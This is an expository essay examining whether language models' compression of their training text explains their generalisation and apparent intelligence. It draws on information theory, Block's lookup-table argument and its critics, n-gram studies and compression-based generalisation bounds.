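# Compact approximation, generalisation and apparent intelligence in language models

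## The claim and the terms needed to test it

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, which run on very large language models, hold conversations, write working code and answer exam questions. Nobody gives these models a dictionary or a grammar to start from. Wright (2026), in *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983*, quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind these models, on how odd this is: the system has "lots of linguistic knowledge, but it wasn't put in by people."

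Why, then, does practice at predicting text produce something that seems intelligent? An episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking (2022) took up the puzzle with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, when the model in question was GPT-3. A popular answer goes like this. The model is far smaller than the text it learned from, so it had no room to store that text and had to compress it. Compressing meant finding patterns, and patterns carry over to new text. Whether "it had to compress, so it had to generalise" explains anything depends on four separate steps:

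1. A language model is a compact approximation, meaning a description much shorter than the thing it stands for which gives nearly the same predictions.
2. Compact, accurate approximations generalise: they do about as well on new examples as on the examples used in training.
3. Generalising over text requires learning the structure behind the text, such as the facts, rules and purposes that led people to write it.
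4. Having that structure is intelligence, or understanding.

Conklin defends the first two outright in *I am, myself, a lossy compression*. Williamson (2026) defends something close to the last two in *AI and humanity's long conversation*, the notes to a lecture for mathematicians, and holds that a system very good at predicting text must have some sort of understanding.

Each step can hold while the next one fails. A photograph that fills 25 megabytes as raw pixels takes up about 3 as a JPEG (the sizes are Conklin's). The JPEG file is compact and accurate, but it is no use for predicting the next photograph. The JPEG scheme, the rule for which details to drop, does carry over to other photographs, and this is what Conklin has in mind. So it matters a good deal whether "short" describes the file or the scheme.

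It is also possible to generalise without learning the structure behind the data. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, imagine a stenographer who rewrites the astronomer Tycho Brahe's catalogue of planetary positions in shorthand. The shorthand might work just as well on other catalogues in the same notation, but it will never help anyone predict where Venus will be. Kepler's three laws also shorten the catalogue, but they can predict where Venus will be because they capture the structure behind Brahe's numbers. Whether capturing that structure amounts to intelligence is still open, since nobody calls a sheet of paper intelligent for having Kepler's laws written on it.

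### What a language model computes

The pieces of text are called tokens, which are words or parts of words. Williamson splits "I've never tickled an echidna!" into ten tokens, with two for "tickled" and three for "echidna". After each token, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, the output might be 0.01, 0.1 and 0.89. To write text, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again.

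A language model turns input into output through a long chain of arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition on lists of numbers. The parameters are the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic, and large models have billions of them. They start out random, so at first every token gets roughly the same probability. Pretraining compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually comes next at each position in an enormous body of text, and adjusts all the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. Williamson gives samples from a small model being trained on Shakespeare. It continues "to be or not" with random letters after 200 adjustments, but by 2,400 it writes lines that pass for Shakespeare at a glance.

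Reinforcement learning comes later. In Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever describes the usual procedure. The model gets a problem, takes perhaps thousands of steps towards a solution, and receives a grade at the end. Training then adjusts every step using that grade, rather than a match with the next token. Conklin says this changes the goal, and with it the standard for which details are worth keeping.

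This matters because "it had to compress" is a claim about pretraining. Williamson likens a model fresh from pretraining to a slightly lossy compression of the internet, as likely to produce insults or lies as the internet is. He credits the later stages with turning it into something that writes code that often compiles. Sutskever, going only by what people posted on Twitter, thought developers were by then using more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. If he was right, some of the behaviour that people find intelligent comes from a source that the four steps leave out.

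### Prediction measured in bits

The link between prediction and compression is exact, and simple cases can be worked out by hand. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. An outcome with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit to record, because one answer settles it. An outcome with probability 1/16 takes 4 bits, because it is like one of sixteen equally likely possibilities, and singling it out takes four answers. In general, an outcome with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so expected outcomes take fewer bits to record than surprising ones.

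Now let a model read four tokens to which it gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/16, 1/2 and 1/4. The costs are 1, 4, 1 and 2 bits, which makes 8 bits in all, or 2 per token. That average is the model's loss:

loss = −(1/n) × Σ log₂ p(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens)

A better model might assign the same tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/2, for a total of 5 bits and a loss of 1.25 bits per token. At 2 bits per token, a text of a million tokens takes up 250 kilobytes. If a model assigned equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 65,536, each token would take 16 bits and the file would be eight times as large.

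Arithmetic coding turns these bit counts into a real file. It divides the line from 0 to 1 among the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities, keeps the stretch for the token that occurs, divides that stretch in the same way for the second token, and so on. In the example, the stretch shrinks to 1/2, then 1/32, 1/64 and 1/256 of the line. The file is a binary number that picks out the final stretch, and anyone with the same model can retrace the divisions to recover the text exactly. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) puts the overhead at no more than 2 bits for a text of any length, so the file in this example takes at most 10 bits. Since pretraining lowers the loss and the loss is file size per token, *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) concludes that developers already train language models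 for maximum compression.

Mazor and colleagues prove that any efficient compressor can serve as an equally good predictor if it preserves order, meaning that texts in dictionary order get codes in the same order. Without that condition, the equivalence fails if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of cryptography assumes that such functions exist. For example, a text might contain a page of scrambled letters followed by the key that generates them. A compressor that reads the whole text can store the key and omit the page, but a predictor working from left to right must predict the scrambled letters before it reaches the key. A good compressor may therefore be a poor predictor. This doesn't undermine the argument about language models, because they are predictors, and a good predictor is always a good compressor.

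A more serious gap is that the 250 kilobytes are useless without the model that decodes them, which may fill many gigabytes. Queloz and Beckmann write the total length as L(M) + L(D|M), the length of the model plus the length of the data given the model. Loss measures only the second part. A program that contained its training text could predict that text with zero loss without having compressed anything. A low loss on the training data therefore does not establish the first step, because it leaves out the size of the model. The goal is a low loss on future data, which nobody has yet. A short model is supposed to help with that because it has less room for the accidents of past data, and this expectation is a small version of the second step.

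### What the model is small compared with

"Compact approximation of something larger" has at least three readings, and people slide between them.

On one reading, the larger thing is a table of every passage that could come before a token, with the true probability of each continuation. No computer could store this table, and nobody could fill it in by counting. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, tried a modest version in 1948, tallying which letters and words tend to follow which. Even the internet is missing some phrases as short as three words. When Williamson wrote, Google found no page with the words "tickled an echidna", so a tally of three-word phrases would have given a perfectly good phrase a probability of zero. The network replaces the table with a calculation that gives every passage a nonzero probability.

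But being smaller than that table does not force a model to find patterns, since even a network with ample room to memorise its whole training set would be minute in comparison. Whether a model has to find patterns depends on its size relative to the training data, and the sources describe this relationship somewhat differently. Williamson notes that neural networks often have far more capacity than their data requires and still generalise well, which he counts among the field's open mysteries. Conklin describes a language model as tens of terabytes of text going into a few gigabytes of parameters, with no space to keep it all. Both can be right about different networks, but only networks of the kind Conklin describes had to compress their training data.

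There is also evidence that models discard much of what they read, regardless of their capacity. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) compares models with a theoretical limit called the information bottleneck, which is the most information a system can discard about its input while keeping what helps to predict the output. The paper reports that pretraining brings models close to this limit, and that a model's closeness to it helps to predict its scores on a wide range of tests. This is a correlation across models, and it supports the first step better than the later ones.

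The larger thing can also be read as a second network. Distillation trains a small model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a large one, the teacher. Unlike the table, the teacher exists, so one can feed it any input and check how far the student departs from it. But a student that closely approximates its teacher can still repeat the teacher's mistakes, so a close match does not mean the student is accurate about text, let alone about the world.

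The remaining reading concerns the fewest bits that would reproduce a single network's behaviour. Seven billion parameters at 16 bits each take up 14 gigabytes. If rounding every parameter to 4 bits leaves the predictions almost unchanged, then 3.5 gigabytes are enough, and the network is simpler than its raw size suggests. This reading is closest to what Queloz and Beckmann call model compression, the shortening of L(M). It is also the one that matters for generalisation bounds, which are proven limits on a model's loss on new data.

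### New examples and new kinds of example

Generalisation also has more than one sense. In the ordinary sense, a model generalises if it does about as well on new examples from the same source as on its training examples. Researchers test this by measuring the model's loss on text held out of training. Most theorems that connect compactness with generalisation cover only this sense, because they assume that the training examples and the new examples come from the same source.

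Out-of-distribution generalisation is success on examples from a different source or of a different kind, and it is much closer to what people mean by cleverness. *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) uses the example of chess and "chmess", which is chess with the rules tweaked. According to the theory, a model succeeds at a task only if its training data contains sufficiently similar tasks, so a task's rarity should hurt models' performance more than people's. Compression gives no obvious protection against this, because a scheme that works very well on its own source can fail badly on others. Conklin points out that an MP3 of a dog whistle would probably lose the only sound in the recording, since the format's designers had human ears in mind.

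Sutskever, who thinks highly of prediction as a way to learn, told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins, but whom he expected to have a less successful career than a classmate who did well after 100 hours.

It is often hard to tell which kind of generalisation a large language model is showing. Its training data covers more or less the whole internet, so a puzzle that looks new may closely resemble one on an obscure web page. Researchers can get a clearer answer from small networks trained on artificial data, because they know exactly what was in the training set.

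### Intelligence and understanding

The last step depends on two words that have no agreed definition, "intelligence" and "understanding". "Intelligence" can mean success across varied tasks, including new ones, which is close to what Queloz and Beckmann call robust competence. "Understanding" can then mean having a model of how the parts of a subject fit together. In their example, a novice driver may know to pull over when the temperature gauge is in the red. A mechanic knows that the radiator cools the fluid, that the fluid cools the engine and that a faulty thermostat can block the flow, and can therefore work out what to do about a fault that no rule covers.

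Under these definitions, intelligence depends on what a system does, while understanding depends on how it is organised internally. Two students can both get perfect marks, one by memorising the answers and the other by grasping the principle, and we can't tell from the marks alone which one understands. Queloz and Beckmann therefore deny that we can infer understanding from predictive success.

The philosopher Robert Brandom, whom they cite as an opponent, rejects the division. He holds that understanding is simply practical mastery, which would leave nothing further to look for inside. The meaning of "intelligence" is also unsettled. Keyon Vafa, who looks for consistent world models in AI systems, says in Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025) that it is unclear how to define artificial general intelligence, the stated goal of companies such as OpenAI.

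Well-known researchers disagree about the last step. Hinton and Sutskever accept it. R&D World quotes Hinton as saying that people understand language "in much the same way as these large language models", and Sutskever told Patel in an earlier interview, in March 2023, that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it. The linguist Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller reject it. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), they grant that models pick up some of the formal structure of language, but maintain that a system that learns from text alone cannot, even in principle, learn what the text means.

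## A lookup table that can hold a conversation

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed what is now called the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine. The machine passes if the judge can't reliably tell which is which. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass an hour-long test. He thought nobody who knew how it worked should call it intelligent.

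English has a finite number of words, so the number of strings of sentences that a person could type in an hour is enormous but finite. Block imagines a large, clever and well-funded team selecting the strings that read as a conversation in which at least one party talks sense, perhaps by asking what his Aunt Bertha would say at each point. The team records these strings on tape. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The judge replies with C, and the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C and types the fourth sentence of one of them. This goes on until the hour is up.

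Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, some programmer thought of that pun as a reply to that very conversation, and the programmer deserves the credit. In a similar example from chess, Jones plays two grandmasters at once by repeating each one's moves against the other. His play on both boards is brilliant, but it is no evidence of how good he is at chess.

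Block accepts that a programmed machine with its own means of learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, just as people do even though their parents helped develop it. He would also call Martians intelligent if they behaved like us but had quite different mechanisms inside. He holds only that the processing matters, and that at least one kind, finding a prepared answer, is not good enough. He says the lookup-table machine lacks "richness" of information processing, but admits that he can't say much about what this richness is.

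If Block is right, good conversation alone can't justify the last of the four steps, from having the structure behind text to being intelligent. Anyone who calls a language model intelligent then has to say how it differs from the tape, and the obvious difference is size.

### How long a table could keep talking

Block considered how large the table would have to be. The psychologist George Miller had estimated that there are about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of 20 words, and Block supposed, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10^15 of them make sense. An hour's test might use 100 sentences, which gives 10^1500 strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block didn't think this weakened his argument, because he was attacking the claim that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to anything. A claim about what intelligence is fails if a counterexample is even logically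 possible.

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts all this and asks how much it matters outside logic. He traces the idea of the table to a 1956 remark by Claude Shannon and the computer scientist John McCarthy, and considers Block's version the strongest argument against the Turing Test. In response, he adds a condition, which he calls the compact conception of intelligence. Under this conception, an agent is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks without storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. This precisely rules out memorised replies, which need exponential storage because every extra word multiplies the number of conversations that need an entry.

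Block had anticipated an amendment like this and made two objections. First, any condition on storage is a condition on what happens inside the machine, so whoever adds one has conceded that behaviour isn't enough. Second, it is unclear how strict the condition should be. Requiring a machine only to put off the explosion for long enough might let the table qualify, while requiring it to avoid the explosion altogether might exclude human brains. Shieber accepts that the condition concerns the inside of the machine, but replies that a judge can check it from the outside, with a tiny chance of error, given some very weak assumptions about physics.

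The first of the check's two parts is a sampling argument, which uses randomly chosen sequences of remarks to estimate what share of all possible sequences a machine can handle. Suppose the machine can handle no more than half. The chance that it handles over three quarters of k randomly chosen sequences is then at most e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 tests and about 1 in 10^27 for 1,000. Good results on a sample are therefore strong evidence that the machine can also handle remarks nobody has tried. A machine that worked by memorising would need entries for those remarks too.

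The other part concerns how many entries could exist. Shieber assumes that the smallest region able to hold one bit is about 10^−35 metres across, which allows 10^105 bits per cubic metre. The part of the universe that could affect any one place is smaller than 10^79 cubic metres, so it could hold fewer than 10^184 bits, which he rounds up to 10^200 to be safe. To estimate how the number of possible conversations grows with length, he uses Shannon's figure of about one bit per character of English, which Shannon obtained in 1951 by having people guess a text one letter at a time. At that rate, each further character doubles the number of conversations the table has to cover. After about 670 characters, which is 140 words or less than a minute of speech, there are more conversations than the universe has bits.

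Even large errors in the assumptions change the estimate little, because it depends on the logarithm of the storage. If Shieber were wrong by 1,000 orders of magnitude, so that the universe could hold 10^1200 bits, the critical length would rise only to about 4,000 characters. That is 800 words, or four minutes of speech at his rate of 200 words per minute.

In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber removes the assumption about the size of the universe by accounting for the time signals need to cross the machine. His published calculations put the 2007 estimate at 36.6 seconds. But storage much more than 36 light-seconds away is useless in a conversation that short, because its contents could not arrive in time. A sphere of that radius supports only 27.2 seconds of conversation, which shrinks the useful sphere again, and the calculation soon settles at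 27.1 seconds. If the information in a region is limited by its surface area instead of its volume, as some work in quantum gravity holds, the figure drops to about 18 seconds. A machine a mile in radius storing a terabit per cubic centimetre would last 5.6 seconds. Shieber concludes that exchanges this short don't amount to a Turing Test, so no table could pass one.

Shieber claims only to have defeated Block's argument. He leaves open whether another argument against the test succeeds, such as John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person follows rules for manipulating symbols he doesn't understand. Block also imagined a computer that predicts what you would type by working out the path of every particle in your body. This example escapes the size limit because the computer's storage doesn't grow exponentially as the conversation gets longer. Block still thought the computer was not intelligent,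 though many people who agree with him about the tape will be less sure about this case.

Shieber's count also has a gap that matters more for language models, because it applies only to a machine that stores a reply for each whole conversation. Block had suggested a hybrid that combines a fairly small number of stored conversations with tricks like those of ELIZA, a program written by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum in the 1960s. ELIZA imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and turning the user's sentences into questions. A hybrid might be small enough to exist, and the count doesn't show that it would be intelligent.

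### Could the table itself be intelligent?

The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, is unimpressed by the hybrid. One trick would be to store the judge's name in a single memory slot, so that the table needs one branch for "My name is Pradeep" and "My name is Fred" instead of two. He grants that this saves space, but it would help little. With turns of up to 500 characters and some restrictions on odd spellings, he counts more than 10^367 things a judge could type in one turn, and about 10^17,500 points in the whole tree of conversations. Cutting the tree down to a feasible size would take serious work on how people represent knowledge and follow a topic. The "tricks" would then be ordinary research in artificial intelligence, and it would no longer be obvious that the program was stupid.

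His main argument is against Block's verdict on the full table. Suppose a program models Aunt Bertha's mind so well that it is as intelligent as she is. The program runs in a loop, reading a remark, updating its stored knowledge and replying. Software that translates programs into machine code often "unrolls" loops, for example by replacing an instruction to do something three times with three copies of that step. Because the test lasts an hour and the possible remarks are finite, one could in principle unroll the Aunt Bertha program completely, with a separate branch for every remark at every turn. The result is a gigantic list of the form "if the judge has typed this, reply with that", which is Block's table.

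Every stage of this rewriting is mechanical and leaves the program's replies unchanged. McDermott can find no plausible stage at which the intelligence disappeared. He suspects that people agree with Block because they picture a clerk leafing through a huge book and notice that the clerk understands nothing. But a person should be compared with the whole table rather than the clerk, and the table might be a bizarrely optimised version of a mind.

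This shows that the toaster verdict is less obvious than it seems, but doesn't refute it. A long series of small changes can add up to a large one, even if no single change looks decisive. Block's supporters can also point out that every stage preserves behaviour, and that the dispute is about whether behaviour settles the matter. Another difficulty is where the replies come from. McDermott himself rules out a table that actors have filled by playing out every conversation, because the judge would then be talking to the actors after a delay. Filling a table from a model of Aunt Bertha also requires working out what she would say in each conversation, and one could argue that the thinking took place then. He answers that mindless rewriting rules do this work, so there is nobody else for the judge to be talking to.

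The disagreement matters less to the argument about language models than to the philosophy of mind. If McDermott is right, an intelligent system need not be compact. That is consistent with the four steps, which take compactness and accuracy together as a sign that a system has found structure. McDermott mentions an early proposal of this kind by Dowe and Hájek, who suggested in 1997 and 1998 that a program in a Turing Test should also be limited to a reasonable size, so that it must have compressed its information about the world.

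### The table behind a language model

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a context window of 1,024 tokens, the most it can read at once. A full window can hold 50,257^1,024, or about 10^4814, different sequences. The largest version of GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, so it can't contain an entry for more than a negligible share of these sequences.

GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, come to 24 billion bits, which is between 2^34 and 2^35. By Shieber's method, at one bit per character, a machine that used all this storage to memorise every possible conversation would run out of room at about 35 characters, or seven words. So GPT-2 doesn't continue a paragraph by finding it in a list of all possible paragraphs.

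*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) proves that any model that produces text one token at a time from a limited window is equivalent to a Markov chain, and so to a table with a row and a column for every possible window. A Markov chain is a system that moves between a fixed set of states with probabilities that depend only on its present state. For a language model, the state is the text now in the window. Each new token moves the model to a new state, and if the window is full, the oldest token drops out.

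Their smallest example has a vocabulary of just 0 and 1 and a window of three tokens. There are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible windows, so the table has 14 rows and 14 columns. Each row contains only two nonzero entries. From 011, for instance, the model can move to 110 or to 111, and nowhere else. Zekri and colleagues trained a small network on a sequence of 40 digits, gave it the possible windows and read off its table. Nobody could do this for GPT-2, but its table is just as well defined:

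Q(window → window with token t added) = p(t | window)

Besides Q, the table that the model computes, the paper defines a reference table Q*, which has the same layout but holds the true probabilities of the language. A language model is a good approximation if Q is close to Q*. For most rows, it's hard to say what the true probabilities would be, because most windows are jumbles of random tokens that no one would write. In practice, the tables are compared using loss on held-out text, which covers only rows that real text reaches.

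The argument from size has a weakness, which is that small size doesn't distinguish good models from bad ones. The relation between a model and its own table Q is exact for every model. A useless one-line program that gives each token a probability of 1/50,257 also has a table with 10^4814 full windows, and it is far shorter than GPT-2. ELIZA ran to about 200 lines of code, and it charmed people for a few minutes but failed when anyone set out to explore its limits. Every possible program is tiny beside the table of possible conversations, so the argument must also require closeness to Q*. The proofs that short models generalise likewise require a low loss on the training text.

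A model also cannot get close to Q* by copying what it has read. For GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, Zekri and colleagues compare about 5 × 10^11 training tokens with roughly 10^9632 nonzero entries in the table. Even if every training token filled in a different entry, practically the whole table would still be blank. The filled entries would also be poor estimates, because almost any window of 2,000 tokens in the training text occurs there only once, and a table of counts would give a probability of 1 to whatever came next. Such a table would fit its training text perfectly and offer no prediction for a new document. A useful model therefore has to depart from the observed counts, by filling in rows it has never seen and spreading probability over more tokens in rows it has seen only once.

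### What happens when people build the table

One way to depart from the counts is to use less of the preceding text. Shannon's word tallies are an early example of an n-gram model, which predicts each word from the n − 1 words before it. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) says this method should work perfectly if n could cover many pages and every reasonable sentence appeared several times. But even the internet lacks many ordinary phrases, and the book puts the largest realistic n at 4 or 5. With n = 3, a model continuing "London is the biggest city in" uses only "city in", so it can't use "London" to determine which country to name.

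A neural language model also has a fixed window, as *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) points out, but it differs from an n-gram model in how it gets from the window to a probability. An n-gram model needs to have seen the few words in its window before. If it hasn't, it needs another rule, and usually it backs off. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) describes how the model drops the oldest word and looks again, repeating this until the remaining context appears in the counts or no context is left, in which case it uses how common each word is overall. Backing off goes beyond lookup because it treats different contexts as equivalent when they end in the same way, which is a crude form of generalisation that a person chose in advance.

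Better storage allows longer matches. The infini-gram model of Liu and colleagues (2024) has no fixed n. For each prediction, it finds the longest stretch of the most recent text that also occurs in the training data and counts what followed it. It comes about as close as anyone has to consulting the training text directly, but it still has to fall back on a shorter stretch whenever a longer one does not occur there.

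Timothy Nguyen's *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (2024) measured how well counts like these reproduce the predictions of trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Nguyen used more flexible rules than ordinary n-grams. Given the words "the tired dog", one rule counts what followed exactly those words in the training data. Another drops "tired" and counts what followed "the dog". A third accepts any word in place of "tired", so that "the brown dog" and "the furry dog" count too. With up to seven tokens of context there are 378 rules. For each context, Nguyen found the rule whose probabilities came closest to the transformer's. That rule's most probable next token matched the transformer's in 79 per cent of contexts in TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories that GPT-4 wrote, and 68 per cent of those in Wikipedia.

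These figures are high for such simple rules, but they don't show that a transformer is mostly an n-gram table. Nguyen selected the best rule for each context after seeing the transformer's output, and with hundreds of rules to try, some will agree by luck. More importantly, nobody has a table that gives the right rule in advance. Knowing that "tired" doesn't matter in one sentence and matters a great deal in another is a large part of knowing how to read, and in this experiment that knowledge came from the transformer. Nguyen himself calls his rules a description of the predictions, not an explanation of them.

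The experiment gives some evidence about how a network fills in missing rows. Nguyen trained five models on the same data in different orders. Where the five gave nearly the same probabilities, some n-gram rule usually came close to them, even if the full context was rare in the training data. He takes this as a sign that transformers learn to back off, relying on part of the context when the full context is too rare to have useful counts.

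Later work suggests that this resemblance is strongest in simpler models and early in training. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) describes earlier experiments with five training runs of a small GPT-2. As training went on, the model's probabilities tracked longer and longer n-grams, starting with the frequency of single words. The paper also mentions neurons in another family of models that appear to respond to a few specific n-grams, and larger models have more of these neurons. So the networks still store some particular phrases alongside whatever else they learn.

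Researchers had noticed that once language models become very good at predicting the next word, their probabilities get worse at predicting how long people's eyes rest on it. In *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, Michaelov and Levy (2026) found that the models whose probabilities best matched the eye-tracking data were also the ones closest to n-gram counts. They suggest that reading time depends on simple n-gram statistics, while the best transformers have learned more complicated ones. If they are right, Nguyen's percentages probably overstate how much a current model resembles a table of counts, because they come from models far smaller than today's leading ones.

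Counting table entries can't show what the more complicated statistics consist of. A network of feasible size can't store a reply to every conversation, but it can store a great many phrases and rules for combining them, which would make it resemble a very large version of Block's hybrid. It can also store procedures that work out an answer from the input, and a small network trained on addition learned one. A network that combines stored phrases and one that works out its answers could have the same number of parameters and the same loss on familiar text.

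## Proofs that compressible language models generalise

If a language model has a low loss on familiar text and a short enough description, a theorem gives a guarantee about how it will perform on new text. Low loss alone gives no such guarantee. The theorem is the most exact version of the second step, from being compact and accurate to generalising, and its proof is mostly counting.

Suppose a test has 40 yes-or-no questions. A model that can only guess has a chance of 2^−40, about one in a trillion, of getting them all right. Now suppose someone searches a large collection of models and finds one with a perfect score. The larger the collection, the weaker the evidence that this model can do more than guess. If every model in the collection has a description of 20 bits, there are at most 2^20 of them, about a million. If they all guess, the chance that any of them scores perfectly is at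 most 2^20 × 2^−40, or about one in a million. If the descriptions are 60 bits long, there can be 2^60 models, and if they all guess, about a million should score perfectly by luck.

### The bound

The general version replaces perfect scores with average losses. A model's excess loss is the amount by which its expected loss on new examples exceeds its loss on the training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

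excess loss ≤ Δ × √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here L is the length of the model's code in bits, n is the number of independent training examples, Δ is the difference between the worst and best possible loss on one example, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024) prove this in a few lines in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*. For a single model chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, bounds the chance of an excess loss above t by e^(−2nt²/Δ²). The proof chooses t separately for each model so that, for a model with an L-bit code, this bound equals δ × 2^−L. Solving for t gives the formula. The codes are prefix-free, meaning that no code is the beginning of another, so the values of 2^−L add up to at most 1. The chance that any model's excess loss is above its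 t is therefore at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the formula holds for every model at once, including the one training selects using the data.

If the loss is the share of answers a model gets wrong, it lies between 0 and 1, so Δ = 1. With n = 100 million training examples and δ = 0.01, a code of 1 million bits limits the excess loss to about 0.06. A model that gets 10 per cent of its training answers wrong will then get at most about 16 per cent wrong on new questions. With a code of 1 billion bits, the formula gives about 1.9, which is vacuous because no error rate can exceed 1. The confidence level hardly matters, because ln(1/δ) adds only 4.6 under the square root, while even the shorter code adds about 693,000. The formula stops being informative at about 2.9 bits of code per training example. To limit the excess to 0.1, the code must fit into about 2.9 million bits, or 360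 kilobytes.

The formula doesn't include the number of parameters, so a network with a billion parameters can have a strong guarantee if it has a short code. But someone has to fix the coding scheme before seeing the training data. Otherwise one could train a network, assign it the code "0" and claim that it compresses to one bit. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (Zhou, Veitch and colleagues, 2018) observes that choosing a compression scheme implicitly means judging some models more plausible than others, because the scheme gives them shorter codes.

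### Accurate on what?

The bound limits only the difference between the training loss and the expected loss on new data, so even a one-line program that guesses uniformly gets a strong guarantee. The guarantee is useful only when the code length and the training loss are both low.

The argument can go wrong when "accurate" means close to a larger network. In *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) found that random noise injected into a layer of a trained network changes the output little. They used this stability to replace a network with one that takes far fewer numbers to describe, and got generalisation bounds orders of magnitude better than earlier ones. But in *Compression Implies Generalization*, Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2021) point out that those bounds apply only to the compressed network.

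A contrived example shows that the gap is real. Suppose a short network classifies photographs well, and a large network gives the same answers on the training photographs but a wrong answer on every other photograph. The short network's guarantee still holds, but it does not extend to the large network, even though the two match perfectly on the training data.

Grønlund and colleagues close the gap by placing a stricter requirement on the compression. For any input, whether or not it is in the training data, the compressed network's output must, with very high probability, be within a small percentage of the original's. They count a training example as a success only if the original network scores the correct answer well above the runner-up. A small change in the scores can't overturn such a large margin, so the guarantee carries over to the original network.

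A generalisation guarantee for a language model with every parameter rounded to 4 bits applies only to the rounded model. That is enough if people run the rounded model, but extending the guarantee to the original requires showing that their predictions agree on new text.

### Memorised noise has no short code

Neural networks can memorise their training data, so limited capacity doesn't explain why they generalise, but a theorem about short codes might. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) demonstrated this capacity in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They used standard image-recognition networks and CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as aeroplanes and frogs. They replaced every label with a random one and trained the networks with unchanged settings. The networks learned the random labels perfectly, but their error on new photographs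 was 90 per cent, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes. The same networks generalise well when trained on the real labels.

This result ruled out a popular classical explanation, set out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), that a learner generalises because the whole set of functions available to it is simple. Such a learner would have to do badly on random labels even in training, and these networks did not. Regularisation, which discourages complicated solutions, does not explain generalisation either, since Zhang and colleagues found that it can improve generalisation but is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. After years of work prompted by the experiment, *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) still found no satisfactory explanation.

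The experiment does not undermine the compression bound, because the bound depends on the code of the particular network that training produces, and networks of the same size can have codes of very different lengths. A random choice among ten labels takes log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, to record, so a full set of random labels for CIFAR10's 50,000 training photographs takes about 166,000 bits. No network design is likely to shorten this record much. There are at most 2^L codes of L bits, so the chance that some code 100 bits shorter than the full record reproduces a random set of labels is at most 2^−100. With L = 166,000 and n = 50,000, the formula gives about 1.07, so the guarantee is vacuous, as it should be for a network that does no better than guessing on new photographs.

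Zhou and colleagues prove a general version, in which the more a training method tends to overfit, the more bits it takes on average to describe the models it produces. They also trained networks on partly random labels and found that, under a fixed compression scheme, the networks that overfitted more took more bits to describe. These results do not show that a network trained on real labels has a short code; to show that, someone has to produce one.

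### From photographs to text

Zhou's group did so for ImageNet, a much larger collection that was then the standard test of image recognition. They used an ordinary compression method, which sets most parameters to zero and rounds the rest to a few shared values. The code records the shared values, the positions of the nonzero parameters, and the value each one takes. The networks worked almost as well with some noise added to their parameters. Digits that noise can change without harm carry no information about what the network does, so the code could in effect be even shorter. This gave the first non-vacuous bound for a realistic ImageNet network.

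Text adds difficulties. Neighbouring tokens are far from independent, and a model can give the actual next token a probability so close to zero that its loss has no upper limit, which leaves Δ undefined. Lotfi and colleagues handled the dependence by treating a whole document as one example. To limit the loss, they mixed a little uniform guessing into every prediction:

p(token) = (1 − α) × p_model(token) + α/V

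where V is the size of the vocabulary. With V = 50,257 and α = 0.1, no token can have a probability below about one in 500,000, so no token can cost more than 19 bits.

The remaining problem was the size of the model. Treating documents as examples makes n small, and Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) note in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* that modern models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. So Lotfi's group trained a version of GPT-2 that was compressible from the start. Its 124 million parameters began at random values that anyone can regenerate from a short seed. Training adjusted only 5,000 to 200,000 numbers, depending on the run, and a fixed random recipe expanded them into changes to the parameters. Rounding the adjusted numbers to a few levels shortened the code further.

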